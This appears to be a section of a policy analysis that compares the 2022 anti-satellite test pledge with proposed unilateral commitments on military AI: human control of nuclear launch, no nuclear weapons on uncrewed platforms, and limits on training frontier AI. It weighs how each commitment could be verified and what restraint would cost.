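Few writers appear to have asked whether the 2022 pledge could serve as a model for AI. The clearest example is *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?*, which Simon Cleobury, head of arms control at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, published in November 2024 with RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Cleobury cites the pledge as a recent moratorium, meaning a state's voluntary suspension of specific military activities, and proposes that states also use moratoria for military AI.

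### Cleobury's proposal

Cleobury argues that a treaty on military AI would be hard to write because arms control usually limits or bans a category of weapon, while AI is a technology that militaries can build into almost anything. When he wrote, states had discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade and still disagreed about whether they needed a new treaty. A government can declare a moratorium without waiting for other states. He thinks such declarations could establish broad principles, particularly that humans keep control of decisions made with AI.

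Cleobury also suggests that if the UN talks on autonomous weapons fail, states could each promise not to develop weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the rules that govern conduct in war. Each state would choose its own wording, which would avoid the argument over definitions. But he concedes that differently worded promises would probably have less impact and would lead to disputes about interpretation. The 2022 pledge had less of this problem because Washington asked every state to renounce the same act.

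His other concessions apply to moratoria in general. A state can revoke one at any time, other states can ignore it, and it rarely comes with verification. He writes that everyone would notice a nuclear or anti-satellite test, but they might not notice a state secretly preparing to resume testing. Rivals may also refuse to support a good idea because of who proposed it. His example is the 2022 pledge, which he says no country opposes in principle. That is a generous reading, since China and Russia called the pledge discriminatory, though they also called it a step in the right direction.

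Earlier arms-control moratoria have a mixed record. Moratoria on nuclear testing came before the negotiations for a test-ban treaty, and although that treaty has still not entered into force, most states now regard testing as unacceptable. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States also stopped producing uranium and plutonium for weapons, but this did not persuade China or Pakistan to negotiate a ban. Verification may explain the difference, although two cases are weak evidence. Outsiders can detect a nuclear explosion much more easily than they can confirm that a factory has stopped production, and most AI commitments seem closer to the production halt in how hard they would be to verify.

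Mallory Stewart came close to Cleobury's comparison in her interview with Kimball and Giacomo. She presented the pledge as part of a general approach to emerging technologies, in which states first agree on which acts are harmful and write binding rules later, but she did not propose an AI version of the pledge. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, takes her models from the Cold War instead. In *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use of AI* (2024), she points to measures such as the Washington–Moscow hotline and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, each addressing one narrow source of misunderstanding.

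### Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons

Cleobury's main AI example is the human-control commitment, a state's promise that people, not AI, will make decisions on using nuclear weapons. Supporters usually cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who correctly judged in 1983 that his warning system's report of an American missile attack was a false alarm.

The idea of promising to keep humans involved in decisions about nuclear use predates the 2022 anti-satellite pledge. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 podcast, the former official Chris McGuire recalls suggesting it at the White House in mid-2021, and Pentagon staff wondering why anyone would do that. He thinks it got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the main statement of US nuclear policy, partly because they had more important concerns. In the review, the United States promised to keep "a human in the loop for all actions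 critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The same year, the United States, Britain and France made a nearly identical promise in a joint paper for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

China took about two more years. According to Cleobury's paper, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed on 16 November 2024 the need to keep people in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

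The Biden–Xi sentence is narrower than the earlier American text. The American text covers actions that inform a nuclear decision, while the Biden–Xi sentence covers only the decision itself. The two leaders also affirmed the need for human control without saying what their own forces would do. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that he would not call it an agreement, only the same sentence in both governments' accounts of a meeting. Cleobury's RSIS paper counts the statement as a form of moratorium. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) takes the stricter view that governments have yet to make formal commitments against letting AI launch nuclear weapons. That seems right about the Biden–Xi sentence but too strict about the three allies, who wrote that they "will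 maintain" human control.

American policy on this point has survived the change of president. Vaddi cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said that a human must remain in the loop and that nobody was considering a change. Congress has restated the principle in a defence bill, which also refers to positive human actions in carrying out nuclear decisions. Vaddi thinks this phrase could apply to commanders in the field as well as to the president.

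China's position is less settled. In September 2026, Representative Ted Lieu, who had introduced a resolution supporting the 2022 pledge, and Senator Ed Markey asked President Trump to secure Xi's commitment to human control of nuclear launches, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). Their request suggests they did not think the 2024 sentence had settled the matter. Trump and Xi met that month and agreed to open a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

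The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major operation without them (Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons, but a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

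Russia is missing from all these statements. It joined China and the United States in a declaration at Shenzhen promising a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) finds no concrete steps in the text and lists no point about AI. President Vladimir Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

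### The Political Declaration

The United States launched a much broader commitment, the Political Declaration, at a summit on military AI in the Netherlands in February 2023. It is non-binding and covers every military use of AI and autonomy, from weapons to payroll. It began as twelve principles that the United States committed itself to. For example, states should be able to audit their AI systems, give each one a well-defined function and reduce unintended bias. CNAS's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023) called the declaration a unilateral statement that Washington should turn into a shared one, and warned that without significant American effort it "could easily die on the vine".

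The United States then issued a revised text with ten principles. It addresses automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, but omits the original provision on nuclear weapons decisions. Kahn wanted the nuclear powers to replace that provision with a separate commitment and thought this could be "an easy win", since American, British and French policy already required human involvement.

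In November 2023 Harris said that 31 countries had endorsed the declaration. The number rose to 49 by January 2024 and 54 by April, fourteen months after the launch. The 2022 pledge had thirteen adherents fourteen months after its own launch. The declaration's supporters came from all five UN regional groups and included Singapore and Malawi, but not China or Russia.

The US declaration on military AI probably spread faster than the anti-satellite pledge because its commitments were less demanding. CNAS considered the broad wording a strength because many countries could easily agree to it, but that breadth also makes a breach hard to identify. Kimball and Giacomo asked Stewart about reports that Israel was choosing targets in Gaza with an AI system called Lavender without carefully checking its output. She said that countries should take steps against automation bias but would not discuss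 the reports. Even with full access to the system, two honest reviewers could disagree about how much checking is enough. There was no such ambiguity about Russia's 2021 anti-satellite test, which clearly broke a satellite into pieces.

### Three commitments compared with the pledge

None of these authors compares AI commitments with the 2022 pledge point by point. The table compares three such commitments with it: human control of nuclear launch, Kahn's proposal to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed platforms, and a limit one state might place on training frontier AI (the most capable models).

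| | 2022 pledge | Human control of nuclear launch | No nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms | Limit on training frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the barred act clearly defined? | Yes | In the central case | Mostly, if missiles are exempt | Depends on the measure |
| Is a breach observable? | Yes | No | Sometimes | Not reliably |
| What does restraint cost? | Little | Little, but perhaps more for Russia | Little for the US, more for Russia | Possibly a great deal |
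| Does a breach harm everyone? | Yes, through debris | Only if it leads to a launch | Only if it leads to an accident or a launch | Disputed |
| Does a rival gain by holding out? | A little | Very little | Possibly | Probably a lot |

A commitment to human control of nuclear launches clearly rules out the central case, in which a computer would order a strike by itself. It also avoids the problem Stewart raised, that governments have no agreed definition of AI, because it requires a person to decide whatever kind of machine would otherwise do so.

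The difficult cases come before and after that decision. McGuire says people sometimes misstate the commitment as "no AI" in nuclear command systems, though he expects AI to be very useful for early warning. But a president with a few minutes to choose among options a machine has ranked may not be exercising much control. Vaddi imagines a president approving a general plan, with autonomous weapons already in the region then carrying out the individual strikes. No American nuclear weapon works this way now. Cases like these support the argument in the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) that agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

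Outsiders could not see a state breach a military AI commitment, because the relevant software and procedures are secret. Experts still describe Perimeter differently, the system, or "dead hand", that the Soviet Union built to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. McGuire treats it as an automated system for making launch decisions. But Kahn (2022), in *Mending the “Broken Arrow”*, writes that it only passed authority to junior officers, who still had to decide. If Kahn is right, Perimeter was compatible with human control. A new system would be harder to judge, because specialists would not have had decades to study it.

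The United States would give up little by promising not to automate its launch decision. McGuire says that automation would add substantial risk for minimal benefit, because the United States has trained its people to carry out a launch order and has planned for an attack that kills its leaders. In his view, Moscow built its Perimeter system because it trusted its own personnel less, so Russia might give up more by making a strict promise. Even if Russia refused, the United States would have no strong reason to abandon its own commitment, since it would gain little by copying Perimeter.

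However, states may have to give up more to make such a promise as time passes. Kahn argued in 2022 that a promise would not require any country to give anything up, because none had yet put machine learning into its nuclear command, early-warning or delivery systems. Two years later, Cleobury wrote that militaries were increasingly using AI to support nuclear command. The central promise would still require little sacrifice, but a broader one about the information that reaches a president could now interfere with systems that militaries want.

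A breach of a military AI commitment also creates less pressure than an anti-satellite test, whose debris gives many countries an immediate reason to complain. An automated launch system could sit unused for decades. The harm would be immense if it failed, but until then no other government could cite any damage.

### What China's agreement shows

One of China's stated objections to the 2022 pledge was that it lacked agreed definitions and a verification system. Yet China accepted human control of nuclear weapons, at least in words, in the Biden–Xi statement, which also lacked both. Affirming a need may not require as much precision as promising to stop testing, but missing verification is still unlikely to have been the main obstacle to China accepting the pledge.

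Fairness is a better explanation. China could say that the United States had finished its own tests before asking others to stop, but it had no such complaint about the statement on human control, which committed both countries to a practice they presumably already followed. How the two governments reached that statement may also have mattered. American officials worked on it with China for about two years, and Xi affirmed it jointly with Biden. The United States announced the 2022 pledge alone, so other countries could only copy it, and Cleobury thinks some governments stayed out because they did not want to support an American initiative. Because the two commitments differ both in fairness and in how they were reached, it is impossible to tell from China's choices which difference mattered more.

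China may have agreed because nobody can check whether it complies. A government can affirm human control and change nothing, while a state that joined the 2022 pledge and then destroyed a satellite in a missile test would be caught within hours. McGuire says that China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy, so the sentence had some value. But it is better evidence that Beijing will accept a jointly written principle than that the principle restrains its forces. A better test would be a jointly written promise whose violation others could detect.

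### Uncrewed platforms

Kahn's second proposal comes closer to that. She wanted the five main nuclear states to pledge, as part of a joint declaration, not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms, especially autonomous ones. Ballistic missiles have no crew either, so the rule needs an exemption for them, which she justified by the chain of people who must act before a missile is launched. States could still dispute which weapons the rule covers. Russia, for example, could describe Poseidon, its nuclear-capable underwater drone, as a long-range torpedo.

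Outsiders can photograph a drone or a bomber, but not a decision procedure. Yet the American B-21 bomber can fly with or without a crew, and the US Air Force has indicated that the bomber will carry nuclear weapons only when a human is flying it. A satellite image would not show whether the air force was keeping to that policy.

Kahn notes that designers can give uncrewed systems greater range and endurance, and that these systems may better survive an enemy's defences. McGuire suspects that the advantage over existing missiles and crewed aircraft is small, and says he would be comfortable with a clear rule against fully autonomous nuclear weapons. Vaddi is less sure that opinion will stay that way over thirty years.

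This proposal most closely resembles the 2022 pledge and has the same political weakness. The United States would renounce something it says it does not intend to do, while Russia would have to give up a weapon it is developing. Russia could reasonably repeat its complaint that the United States only offers to ban what it does not need.

### Limits on training frontier AI

A limit on training resembles the pledge less than either nuclear commitment does. Governments carry out missile tests themselves, but private companies train most frontier models, so a state would first have to bind its own firms by law.

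A military AI pledge would also need a measurable limit. One option is a numerical cap on the total computation a developer may use to train a model, but a fixed cap would loosen as methods improved. If the computation needed for a given result halved every year, then after three years a developer could stay under the same cap and achieve a result that once took eight times as much computation. Limiting what models can do would avoid this problem, but only if governments agreed on how to test their capabilities. Perry World House argues that fears about the pace of AI are often overstated in arms control, because militaries absorb new technology slowly. That may be true for nuclear command systems, but it is much less reassuring for a rule about training itself.

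Large data centres are hard to hide because they need big buildings and a lot of power. But an outside observer cannot reliably tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions, and a developer might spread one training run over several sites. Other states would need access to records from the chips or visits by inspectors to find out, whereas the 2022 pledge operated without such full verification.

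The largest difference is how much states would have to give up. In the interview where he described the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent said that human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition". He also said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Reuters quotes him as saying China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips. If so, the United States could perhaps slow down for a while and stay ahead, but he concluded the opposite. In September, Xi had urged AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

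A state might still limit itself if it believed that training a more powerful model could cause a catastrophe, since its own people would suffer too. That belief would have to be strong, because a rival that ignored the limit could catch up or pull ahead. Governments also disagree about this danger, whereas they agree that debris exists. A conditional limit, like Andropov's 1983 moratorium on launching anti-satellite weapons, would reduce the risk of falling behind, but the state would need to know whether its rivals were holding back, which it could not learn by watching from outside.
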